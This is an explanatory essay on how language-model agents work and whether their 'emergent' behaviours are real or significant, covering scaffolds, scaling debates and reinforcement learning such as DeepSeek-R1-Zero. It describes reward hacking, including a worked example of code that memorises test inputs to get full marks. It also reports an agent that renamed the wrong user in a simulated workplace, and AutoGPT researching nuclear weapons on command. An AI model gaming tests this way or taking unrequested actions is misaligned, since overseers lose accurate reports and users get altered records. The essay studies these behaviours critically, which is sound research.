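# Emergent agentic behaviour in language-model systems, and whether it matters as much as claimed

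## How a language-model agent works

A language-model agent is a computer program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop to work on a task. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and researchers put them in groups to study how they interact. Agents sometimes do things that nobody instructed or programmed them to do, such as correcting their own work, settling on conventions with other agents, or acting outside their assigned task. People disagree about how to interpret this behaviour, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each part of an agent does.

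The programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the term "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. His post, *Building effective agents*, recommended Anthropic's December 2024 post of the same name, which separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in each one, whereas in an agent the model decides which step comes next. Unplanned behaviour is mostly a question about agents in this narrower sense, because anyone can read the order of a workflow's steps in its code.

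### Predicting text, and the training that follows

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens z₁, …, zₙ and computes a probability p(zₙ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₙ) for every token that might come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This process produces everything a model writes, including each command that an agent issues.

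The probabilities come from training, and Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts that text well. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a question, the base model may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper, because either could follow in a real document. Developers then train the model on prompts paired with suitable answers, which makes it follow instructions, and on people's judgements of which answers they prefer. Some also use reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the outputs that scored well more probable.

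Examples in a prompt can also steer a model without changing its parameters. If the prompt opens with a few solved problems, a large model tends to continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the first agents depended on it.

### Tool calls and the loop

A model's text has no effect on the world until other software acts on it. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model the name, purpose and inputs of each available tool. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, known as a tool call, the surrounding software runs the operation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model requests the weather in San Francisco and the developer's program replies with the text "15 degrees". With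 a different tool, the same mechanism can send an email or delete a file.

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of its coding agent, uses the same vocabulary.

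To illustrate the division of labour, suppose a user asks how many people rode the trams in Velmouth, an imaginary town, in 2025. The scaffold provides two tools, one that searches the web and one that opens a page.

| Step | What the model chose | What the scaffold supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Standing instructions, descriptions of the two tools, the user's question |
| 2 | To open the tram operator's statistics page | The request to the operator's server, and the text of its reply: an error message, because the server has failed |
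| 3 | To search for Velmouth tram figures elsewhere, instead of giving up or trying the same page again | The search, and a list of results that includes a newspaper article and a report by the town council |
| 4 | To open the council's report and leave the newspaper alone | The text of the report, which gives 4.2 million passengers |
| 5 | To answer "4.2 million", name the council as the source and mention that the operator's site was down | A check that the reply holds no further tool call, then the end of the loop and delivery of the answer |

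At step 3, the agent tries the council after the operator's site fails, although the scaffold has no rule telling it to. In that sense nobody programmed the behaviour, but the scaffold's designers did choose to pass the error on as text instead of letting the program crash, and they provided a search tool. Saying that nobody programmed it can also be misleading because the model's training may have contributed. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with those tools as a result.

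Changing the scaffold can also change an agent's behaviour when the model stays the same. While building an agent to repair software, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with file paths after it had moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped. They wrote that they spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. Anyone comparing two agents therefore has to check whether the models, the scaffolds or both are different.

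Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the loop as a formula. At step t the model draws an action aₜ from a probability distribution π(· | hₜ, mₜ), where hₜ is the history so far (the task, the past actions and their results) and mₜ is whatever memory the system keeps. The possible actions are every tool with every valid input, plus Finish, which carries the final answer. The formula doesn't limit the number of steps, but developers often do, because an agent that never chose Finish would keep running and costing money indefinitely.

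Long runs have another weakness, which Anthropic's engineers call compounding errors. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, all the steps in a twenty-step task will succeed only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). An agent that notices a failure and works round it, as the tram agent did, can still complete the task, which is a large part of why people who build agents care so much about self-correction.

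### Memory, sub-agents and groups

The model retains nothing of a conversation between runs, so the scaffold has to send the history again each time. OpenAI explains that when a user adds a message to a Codex conversation, the new prompt includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. This history is the agent's short-term memory, and it is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Xu and colleagues add that the raw record of a long run is too bulky and noisy to stay useful. Many systems therefore summarise finished work, or store notes outside the model and fetch them when they seem relevant. One such system, Reflexion, has the model write down lessons from failed attempts and includes them in the prompt for later ones. These notes can help the agent do better on its second try, which looks like learning from the outside even though the model's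 parameters have not changed.

A tool can also be another agent. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers arrangement, a central model splits a task into parts, hands them to other models, often called sub-agents, and combines their results. A programmer decides that delegation will happen, but the central model determines what to delegate based on the task. In a software project, for instance, nobody may know beforehand how many files need changing.

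Agents can also exchange messages without a central controller. One agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input, whose output may return to the first, and the exchange can move in a direction that no single prompt specifies. Plaat and colleagues describe a branch of research that sets up such groups to study cooperation and social norms. These exchanges make it possible for a group to show behaviour that none of its agents shows alone.

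### From prompts to training

In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its present form in *ReAct*, where a model alternated between written reasoning and action. For their main experiments, they relied on in-context learning rather than training, putting one to six worked examples in the prompt. Each example was a person's record of thoughts, actions and observations. To answer questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

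ReAct's results were more mixed than its later fame suggests. It beat earlier systems, which had learned from thousands of examples, by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On the Wikipedia questions it got 27.4 per cent right, against 29.4 per cent for the same model reasoning without tools. The tools did change the kind of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues read samples of failed answers and found invented facts behind 56 per cent of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. ReAct typically failed because of faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thought and action in a loop.

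*ReAct* credits its gains to interleaving reasoning with action. A later paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes this. It varied the examples in the prompt and traced performance to how closely they resembled the task. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. If that is right, part of what looked like planning was copying patterns from similar examples. The finding concerns agents that work from prompted examples and does not necessarily apply to models trained to use tools.

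Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, moved tool use into training. The researchers, mostly at Meta, had a fairly small model with 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, for example a calculator call just before a percentage. They ran each call and kept it only if it helped the model predict the words that followed. The test was L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the calls they had kept, without anyone labelling by hand where a tool would be useful.

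The trained model scored 40.4 per cent on one set of arithmetic problems, against 14.0 per cent for GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. But it was not yet an agent. The team allowed it one tool call per question, and it could not feed the result of one tool into another or rephrase a search that had gone badly, so the Velmouth task would have ended at step 2.

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user gave it a goal in plain language and left the model to break the goal into sub-tasks and carry them out by browsing the web and working with files. AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. One user told a version of it to destroy humanity, and it researched nuclear weapons and posted rude remarks on Twitter about people.

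The agent loop existed in 2023, but the models were not good enough at working within it. Users found that AutoGPT kept repeating itself, made things up, and cost money at every step. Its developers blamed poor memory, saying that the program lost track of what it had done and tried the same sub-task again. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, noted that it had little ability to engage with the real world and no benchmarks. When they tested agents of this type on simulated shopping and household tasks, they got significantly better results by adding suggestions from models trained on demonstrations of the task. *AutoGen* (2023), which presents a framework for several agents to converse and divide the work, describes AutoGPT struggling with tasks that have complex rules. Its authors were promoting an alternative, so their verdict is not the most neutral, but it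 fits what users reported.

Developers then began to train models for the loop itself. In April 2025, OpenAI announced two models in *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* that it had trained by reinforcement learning to use tools and to judge when to use them. According to an OpenAI document released with them, these models search the web, run code or crop an image partway through their reasoning. In 2026, Xu and colleagues listed reinforcement learning on feedback from tools and environments among the established ways of preparing a model for long chains of tool calls. In ReAct a person had to write out example steps, but in this kind of training a developer can score only the outcome, so the model may settle on steps that nobody had in mind.

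Writers on AI now commonly claim that agents do things nobody designed. They often add a much bigger claim, that such behaviour foreshadows transformative impact, meaning a change in the economy or in science comparable to the industrial revolution. One supposed path to that change is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. In their 2025 survey, Plaat and colleagues drew reasoning, acting and interacting as a "virtuous cycle" in which agents generate data for further training, provided that people or programs check it. The 2026 textbook, largely by the same people, labels a similar diagram a "recursive self-improvement cycle". The diagram shows how such a process might work but doesn't measure how far it has got.

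Agents can behave in ways their designers didn't plan without having a large economic effect, and the reverse is also possible. An agent can find an unplanned way round a broken server without affecting the economy. Agents that only did what their designers intended could still take over a great deal of work if they were cheap and reliable enough.

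## What counts as emergent behaviour

Researchers often describe unplanned behaviour as "emergent", a word that computer scientists borrowed from physics and biology. The physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea in *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay arguing that a complex system can have properties that nobody could predict by knowing its parts. Writers on language models use the word for at least four things, and they sometimes offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

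### Four meanings of the word

In the best-known sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). One of the paper's examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where scores began to climb sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, made a similar jump at 68 billion. Observing a single agent can't show that an ability is emergent in this sense, because that requires comparing models of different sizes.

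A learned behaviour is one that training produced although nobody specified it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, discuss OthelloGPT, a model that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers didn't explicitly train it to track the board, but they found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. They didn't compare larger and smaller models, so this claim of emergence doesn't depend on a jump in ability between model sizes.

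An unrequested action is something an agent does during use without being told to by the user or the scaffold. The tram agent's detour to the town council was a mild case. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a more troubling one from a simulated workplace, where an agent couldn't find a particular user and renamed a different user to match.

Group-level behaviour is a pattern among interacting agents that none of them shows alone. In 2023, Park and colleagues simulated a small society of language-model agents and watched how information spread through it. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues write in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) that nudging a single agent was enough to draw others into complex behaviour.

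Arguments go wrong when someone treats evidence about one of these kinds of emergence as evidence about another. Suppose a critic shows that the jump in arithmetic came from the way researchers scored the answers. That undermines the claim that the ability appeared abruptly, but it doesn't change the fact that the agent in the simulated workplace gave a user the wrong name. The renaming also doesn't show that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, since a smaller model might have done the same. And a learned behaviour can be one the user requested, as when training makes a model check its work and the user asks it to do so.

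Miehling and colleagues come close to this mistake. They argue that researchers who study single models underestimate what systems of interacting agents can do, but the worrying examples they open with, including the renamed user, involve single agents. They also count an agent's dealings with its environment as interaction, so the examples are consistent with their thesis without being evidence that a group can have abilities its members lack.

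### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Abrupt abilities worried people because nobody could predict them. Wei and colleagues cite a test of word meaning that GPT-3 failed even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, but Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design. The size at which an ability appears can also vary between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks that GPT-3 and a version of LaMDA had failed, though both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

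*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a different explanation, which is that the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model picks each token correctly with probability p, and p rises smoothly with the number of parameters N. The paper uses p = exp(−(N/c)^α) as an illustration, where c is positive and α is negative, so p approaches 1 as N grows. If an answer contains L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero at moderate values of p and rises sharply as p nears 1. The number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls steadily over the same range.

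Krakauer and colleagues report that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1, 8 and 80 per cent of three-digit addition problems right. If each answer has three digits, and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, these scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits correct. Random guessing would get 10 per cent of digits correct, so on these assumptions even the smallest model had learned something about addition.

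Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added test questions to measure accuracy more finely, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, for instance by giving credit only if the model classified every image in a set correctly.

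Many claims of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench abilities an earlier annotator had marked as emergent appeared under one of two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the expected text. The other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the right option has the highest probability, and no marks otherwise.

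Wei and colleagues had already written that exact-match scoring might make gradual progress look like a jump, but they considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking also has a threshold. With two options, the mark goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right answer rises from 49 to 51 per cent. They rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer. The jumps they examined disappeared.

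Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues agree on more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They objected that no one could predict from this when the scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought Schaeffer and colleagues' critique hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages. They had no access to several of the models, including Gopher and PaLM.

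Schaeffer made a broader claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." His experiments compared the scores of larger and smaller models, so they can't show whether a group of agents can do more than its members can alone, which is what that phrase would normally mean.

### What a smooth improvement does to a long task

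Errors compound over long agent runs by the same arithmetic, with steps in place of tokens. The table extends the earlier twenty-step example to other accuracies and run lengths. It again assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never recovers from a failed step.

| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of 20, on average | 5-step tasks finished | 20-step tasks finished | 100-step tasks finished |
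|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 33% | 1% | almost none |
| 90% | 18 | 59% | 12% | almost none |
| 95% | 19 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the share of twenty-step tasks the agent finishes rises from 1 per cent to 82 per cent. Someone who saw only the completion rates might well think the agent had acquired a new ability.

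The jump can matter a great deal in practice even though it comes from smooth improvement. If an agent moves a company's payroll to new software and gets 19 of 20 steps right, the staff may not be paid. The company needs the whole task done, so scoring each step separately would overstate how useful the agent is to it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge something like this, writing that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences. But plenty of work keeps most of its value despite a mistake. A twenty-paragraph translation with one bad paragraph is still useful if somebody can spot the bad one.

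A jump on a test also needn't produce a jump in the economy, because real tasks vary in length. If a firm had equal numbers of the three kinds of task in the table, the share its agents finished would rise from 11 per cent to 24, then 38, then 71. That improvement is large but steadier than the one in the twenty-step column. Smooth improvement in single-step accuracy also helps forecasters, who can measure it before the agent can finish the whole task.

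The assumptions are crude, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the independence assumption is false for tokens. For agents, the biggest omission is recovery from errors. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, always notices a failed step, and can retry it once with the same chance of success. Its effective accuracy rises to 96 per cent, and it finishes 44 per cent of twenty-step tasks instead of 1 per cent. A programmer could make that change by adding a check and a retry to the scaffold, without touching the model. The 44 per cent figure is optimistic, because an agent that misread the instructions the first time will probably misread them again.

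### A stricter standard

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, think that most of this debate misuses the word "emergent". In their view, a system has an emergent property when a much shorter description of the system becomes enough to predict what it will do. For example, engineers can use quantities such as mass and pressure to work out how water flows, without following any molecule. Researchers would need more than good performance to call a model's ability emergent. They would have to find a similarly small set of variables inside the model that explains the ability and lets them ignore the individual parameters.

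One proposal lists five conditions for emergent behaviour, at least some of which should hold. Adding more parts may reorganise the system so that it can be described more simply. The system may change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. The model may compress what it has learned and perform better by using the compressed version. It may develop a new internal alphabet for encoding regularities. Finally, it may use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

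On this view, a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Describing water as a fluid doesn't require any sudden change. A computer program that fails without its last line improves suddenly when someone adds it, but Krakauer and colleagues say the suddenness doesn't make the improvement emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish a language model from a body of water. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, and nobody adjusts them one by one. Training adjusts every parameter of a model, using text that already contains an enormous number of facts and procedures. The more of these the text contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it can do something useful. If extensive training has in effect programmed a behaviour into the model, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent. By that standard, much of what other writers count as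 learned behaviour would not be emergent.

OthelloGPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the game Othello, is one of the better candidates for emergent behaviour because researchers found something resembling a compact model of the board inside it. The case is still uncertain. A later study concluded that the internal model was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on this model to predict legal moves.

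This standard is useful for deciding what a model has learned but a poor guide to consequences. An agent that renames users in a real company would cause trouble whether or not anyone found a compact description of its internals. The standard is also hard to apply to commercial agents, because outside researchers usually see only what the agents do.

### Groups, and whether there is an agent at all

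La Malfa and colleagues make a related complaint about research on groups of agents. They analysed more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few defined a clear way to measure it. In most, researchers ran the agents and reported the most notable results. Park and colleagues, for instance, never define emergence formally. In another project, researchers let agents build societies in the video game Minecraft for a long time and then described what they found interesting. Slides accompanying the critique call this "just observational hype."

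They also question how much of the cooperation comes from the agents themselves. Developers mostly train language models to answer users, with little or no training in dealing with other models. In many systems a central program assigns the roles and passes one agent's output to the next, so cooperation may be a by-product of the initial instructions. They propose defining emergence relative to the goals the agents were given. If researchers tell agents to maximise productivity and one finds a way to cheat the reward, the researchers can measure that outcome. If the agents started pursuing some other goal, that would be a different kind of emergence.

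They answer this complaint in their paper by pointing out that biologists also recognised the flocking of birds and the organisation of ant colonies by watching. That is a fair defence of observation as a way to discover patterns, but scientists can now also reproduce flocking with three rules: each bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. They can then remove a rule to see what changes. Most of the studies that La Malfa and colleagues reviewed only described the behaviour.

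Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that to say an agent did something, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in the next one, and describe it without contradiction. Language models make all of this difficult because they keep no memory between calls, produce different outputs from the same prompt, can behave differently after small changes of wording, and deal with the world only through text. In their view, a scaffold with memory helps but doesn't remove these problems. They don't object to using such systems, but they want developers to measure how stable the systems are before, during and after deployment.

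Miehling and colleagues set a lower bar, treating agency as a matter of degree. A system has some agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A language model qualifies at a low level, but a thermostat doesn't because it has no such representation. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the idea of measuring agency in a model at all. They think agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, depending on the situation. They warn that a company can benefit from this, because the "agent" may then be blamed for what the company's product does.

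We can weigh the evidence without settling much of this disagreement. Randomness alone doesn't seem to rule out agency, since a good poker player is deliberately unpredictable. But Perrier and Bennett's observations affect what an experiment can establish. If the same prompt can lead to different actions, a single run shows only that a behaviour is possible. Researchers have to repeat the run many times, report how often the behaviour occurred, and vary the prompt's wording to see whether it persists.

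### Rival explanations

When an agent or a group does something striking, there are at least five other explanations to exclude before calling it emergent.

Behaviour that looks emergent may come from an instruction, perhaps an indirect one. In Park and colleagues' simulated society, the behaviour that spread began with an instruction to one agent. Its spread could still be a group-level pattern, even though the idea didn't come from the group. The scaffold may also be responsible. For example, agents may appear to have divided the work among themselves when a central program assigned the tasks.

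Training data is harder to deal with, because everything a model does depends on its training in some way. A rival explanation therefore has to be that the training data included this task, or one very like it, and that the model is reproducing that material. Krakauer and colleagues note that researchers seldom know what a model's training data contains, which makes it hard to tell a general ability from memorisation or a shortcut. Critics have raised this objection to the naming game, an experiment in which agents settle on shared names, because a model's training data may have included descriptions of the game.

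Behaviour that looks emergent may be the result of human intervention. A person can write an agent's message, choose which outputs to publish, or step in when a run goes badly. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, humans may have written some of the posts.

The last explanation is chance. If an agent does something odd in 1 per cent of runs, a researcher who carries out 100 runs has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Chance results also become more likely when there are many measurements to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 families of models. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although their own figures multiply to about 88,000. Even among 88,000 combinations, a few could easily show a jump by chance.

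| Rival explanation | A check that would help exclude it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Publish the whole prompt, and repeat the run with the suggestive parts removed |
| Scaffold | Keep the model and change the software around it |
| Training data | Use a task invented after the model's training ended, or change its surface details |
| Human intervention | Record who or what issued every action, and publish the failed runs as well |
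| Chance | Decide in advance what to count, then report the number of runs and how often it happened |

How much each of these explanations matters depends on the claim. Training is the expected cause of a learned behaviour, so attributing the behaviour to training doesn't refute a claim of emergence unless the model was copying. Human intervention would refute a claim that agents had organised themselves, but it has little to do with whether larger models are better at arithmetic.

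### Three tests of significance

To support a large claim about agents, a behaviour should meet three conditions. It has to be real, meaning that it happened as described and relevant rival explanations don't account for it. It has to be repeatable, preferably by people who didn't make the original claim and with more than one model. And it has to change outcomes outside the test setting, for example by saving someone work, causing a loss, or producing a result that others use.

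A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. The jump in arithmetic scores appeared in both GPT-3 and LaMDA, so it's repeatable with that scoring method. It had little direct practical importance because people already had calculators. The agent in the simulated office may really have renamed a user, but a single anecdote doesn't show how often agents take such shortcuts, and the renaming affected no one outside the simulation.

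Repeatability matters most for prediction. An agent that deletes a company's records once has done damage even if nobody can make it happen again. But an investor deciding whether agents will replace a department, or a regulator deciding whether such deletions are a general danger, needs to know how often agents succeed or fail.

Passing the third test also falls far short of showing transformative impact. An agent that saves an accountant an hour a week passes, because it has changed an outcome outside the evaluation. Showing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would require evidence of how many people save that hour, what they do with it, and whether the savings keep growing.

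## Training experiments: new skills or old ones made more frequent

An agent that goes back to correct a mistake may have learned to do so in training, even if nobody showed it an example. Reinforcement learning is a likely source, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new skills or makes the model do more often what it already did occasionally. The answer affects forecasts, because if training only makes old behaviour more frequent, gains from it should slow once the model does those things reliably.

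### What an ideal training run would do

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows as the model moves away from the one it started as. If training worked perfectly, the outcome would follow a short formula:

T = Q exp(R/β) / Z

Q is the probability of a behaviour in the starting model, and T is its probability after training. R is the reward for that behaviour, and β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. Z is the sum of Q exp(R/β) over all possible behaviours, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

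The formula is a standard result. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, derive it by finding the probabilities that maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how much the model has changed. This measure, the sum of T log(T/Q) over all behaviours, is infinite if T gives any probability to a behaviour that had none under Q, so the ideal trained model gives such behaviours no probability.

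Suppose a model checks a doubtful calculation 1 per cent of the time, and checking earns 1 more unit of reward than carrying on. Training multiplies the odds of checking by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 that factor is about 148, which raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 3 to 2. The table gives the resulting probabilities for this behaviour and two rarer ones with the same reward advantage.

| Probability before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
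|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |

Some developers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the latest version. In the ideal case, two rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1, because the second round multiplies the odds again. The penalty then limits how much the model changes in each round but not how much it changes in total, although a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

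Song and Zhu tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. In one task the model chose which of 8 safety tests to run next, and in the other it chose which of 12 steps in a heat-conduction problem to check next. The prompt didn't reveal the reward for each option. They trained the model for eight rounds and sampled 4,096 choices from every starting point after each round. The predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. To make these predictions, they had to fit one number per task for how far real training fell short of the ideal. The model behaved as if β were about three times its nominal value.

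The "potential" in Song and Zhu's title is a height assigned to each option so that the model tends to move downhill from one option to the next. A single set of heights described the model's choices better as training went on. The reward scheme largely accounts for this, because Song and Zhu gave each option the same reward whichever option the model came from. When they added rewards that depended on the route, the correlation between heights and choices in the last round fell from 0.78 to as low as 0.46.

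The experiment can't show whether training creates skills, because Song and Zhu fixed the options in advance. The model chose from seven options in the first task and four in the second, and training could not add new ones. They acknowledge leaving open whether a model can reach useful states it doesn't already visit. They also expect the states of a realistic agent, such as its execution logs, to be hard to define.

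### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran the best-known experiment that left the model's range of behaviour unrestricted. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company applied reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the requested layout, and gave no credit for any particular way of reasoning. During training, the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

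Its answers also became longer and included more checks and alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In a much-quoted example, the model breaks off a calculation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. DeepSeek took this as evidence that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself.

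When only correctness is rewarded, this training method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training scored each answer's reward r against the group as (r − mean)/(standard deviation). If one answer is right and 15 are wrong, the right one gets 3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so training makes the right answer's tokens more probable. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time will have at least one right answer in about 15 per cent of groups. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that falls to about one group in 60,000. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical barrier to learning a behaviour is that it may be too rare to turn up in training.

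In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. The base model already showed self-reflection in some answers, writing "aha" and "wait" and going back over its work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

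They also found that an unsuitable prompt can hide what a base model is able to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics tests when given only the question, and 0.0 per cent when the question was in DeepSeek's prompt format. If training started with DeepSeek's format, the score would show a large gain, but part of that gain would come from recovering an ability the model already had.

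*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracks the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked it up after training on written-out reasoning. In OLMo-3, whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training, "wait" appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after a later stage that included reasoning text. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

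So a model can get much better at mathematics without saying "wait", and a model that does say it probably learned to from training data. Reinforcement learning may still change how well a model uses the word. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes into half-finished solutions and checked whether the model expressed doubt within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at distinguishing mistakes from correct steps when expressing doubt, although it also became readier to express doubt in general.

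### Habits that come from the scoring

Longer answers are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem. DeepSeek's method divided each answer's contribution to training by its length, so a long wrong answer received a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this can make wrong answers grow longer during training. When they removed that division and a second adjustment, wrong answers stopped growing and accuracy did not fall. DeepSeek also reports that scores and answer lengths jumped at step 8,200, when it raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Anyone who saw only the plotted scores and lengths could mistake the effect of that change for a sudden improvement in the model's reasoning.

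Reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way the designers didn't intend, is a more serious product of training. In the formula, R is whatever the scoring program awards. Suppose the program marks code by running it on five test inputs. A model could solve the problem properly, or it could take a shortcut by writing code that recognises the five inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both earn full reward, and anything else earns none. If the starting model solves the problem properly in 0.1 per cent of attempts and takes the shortcut in 1 per cent, ideal training at β = 0.1 would preserve that ten-to-one ratio, and the trained model would take the shortcut in 91 per cent of attempts.

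DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning could exploit flaws in such networks. It used them for DeepSeek-R1, a later model also meant for general conversation, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had seen that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. A program that checks a final number is harder to exploit, but many agent tasks can't be checked so simply.

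Reward hacking doesn't require a new skill, because a model only has to try the exploit occasionally for training to make it common. This learned behaviour may therefore have consequences whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or only makes existing ones more frequent.

### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model's average score rises from 30 to 60 per cent, it might be solving problems it never could before, or solving the same ones more often. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@1 is 1 per cent and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent.

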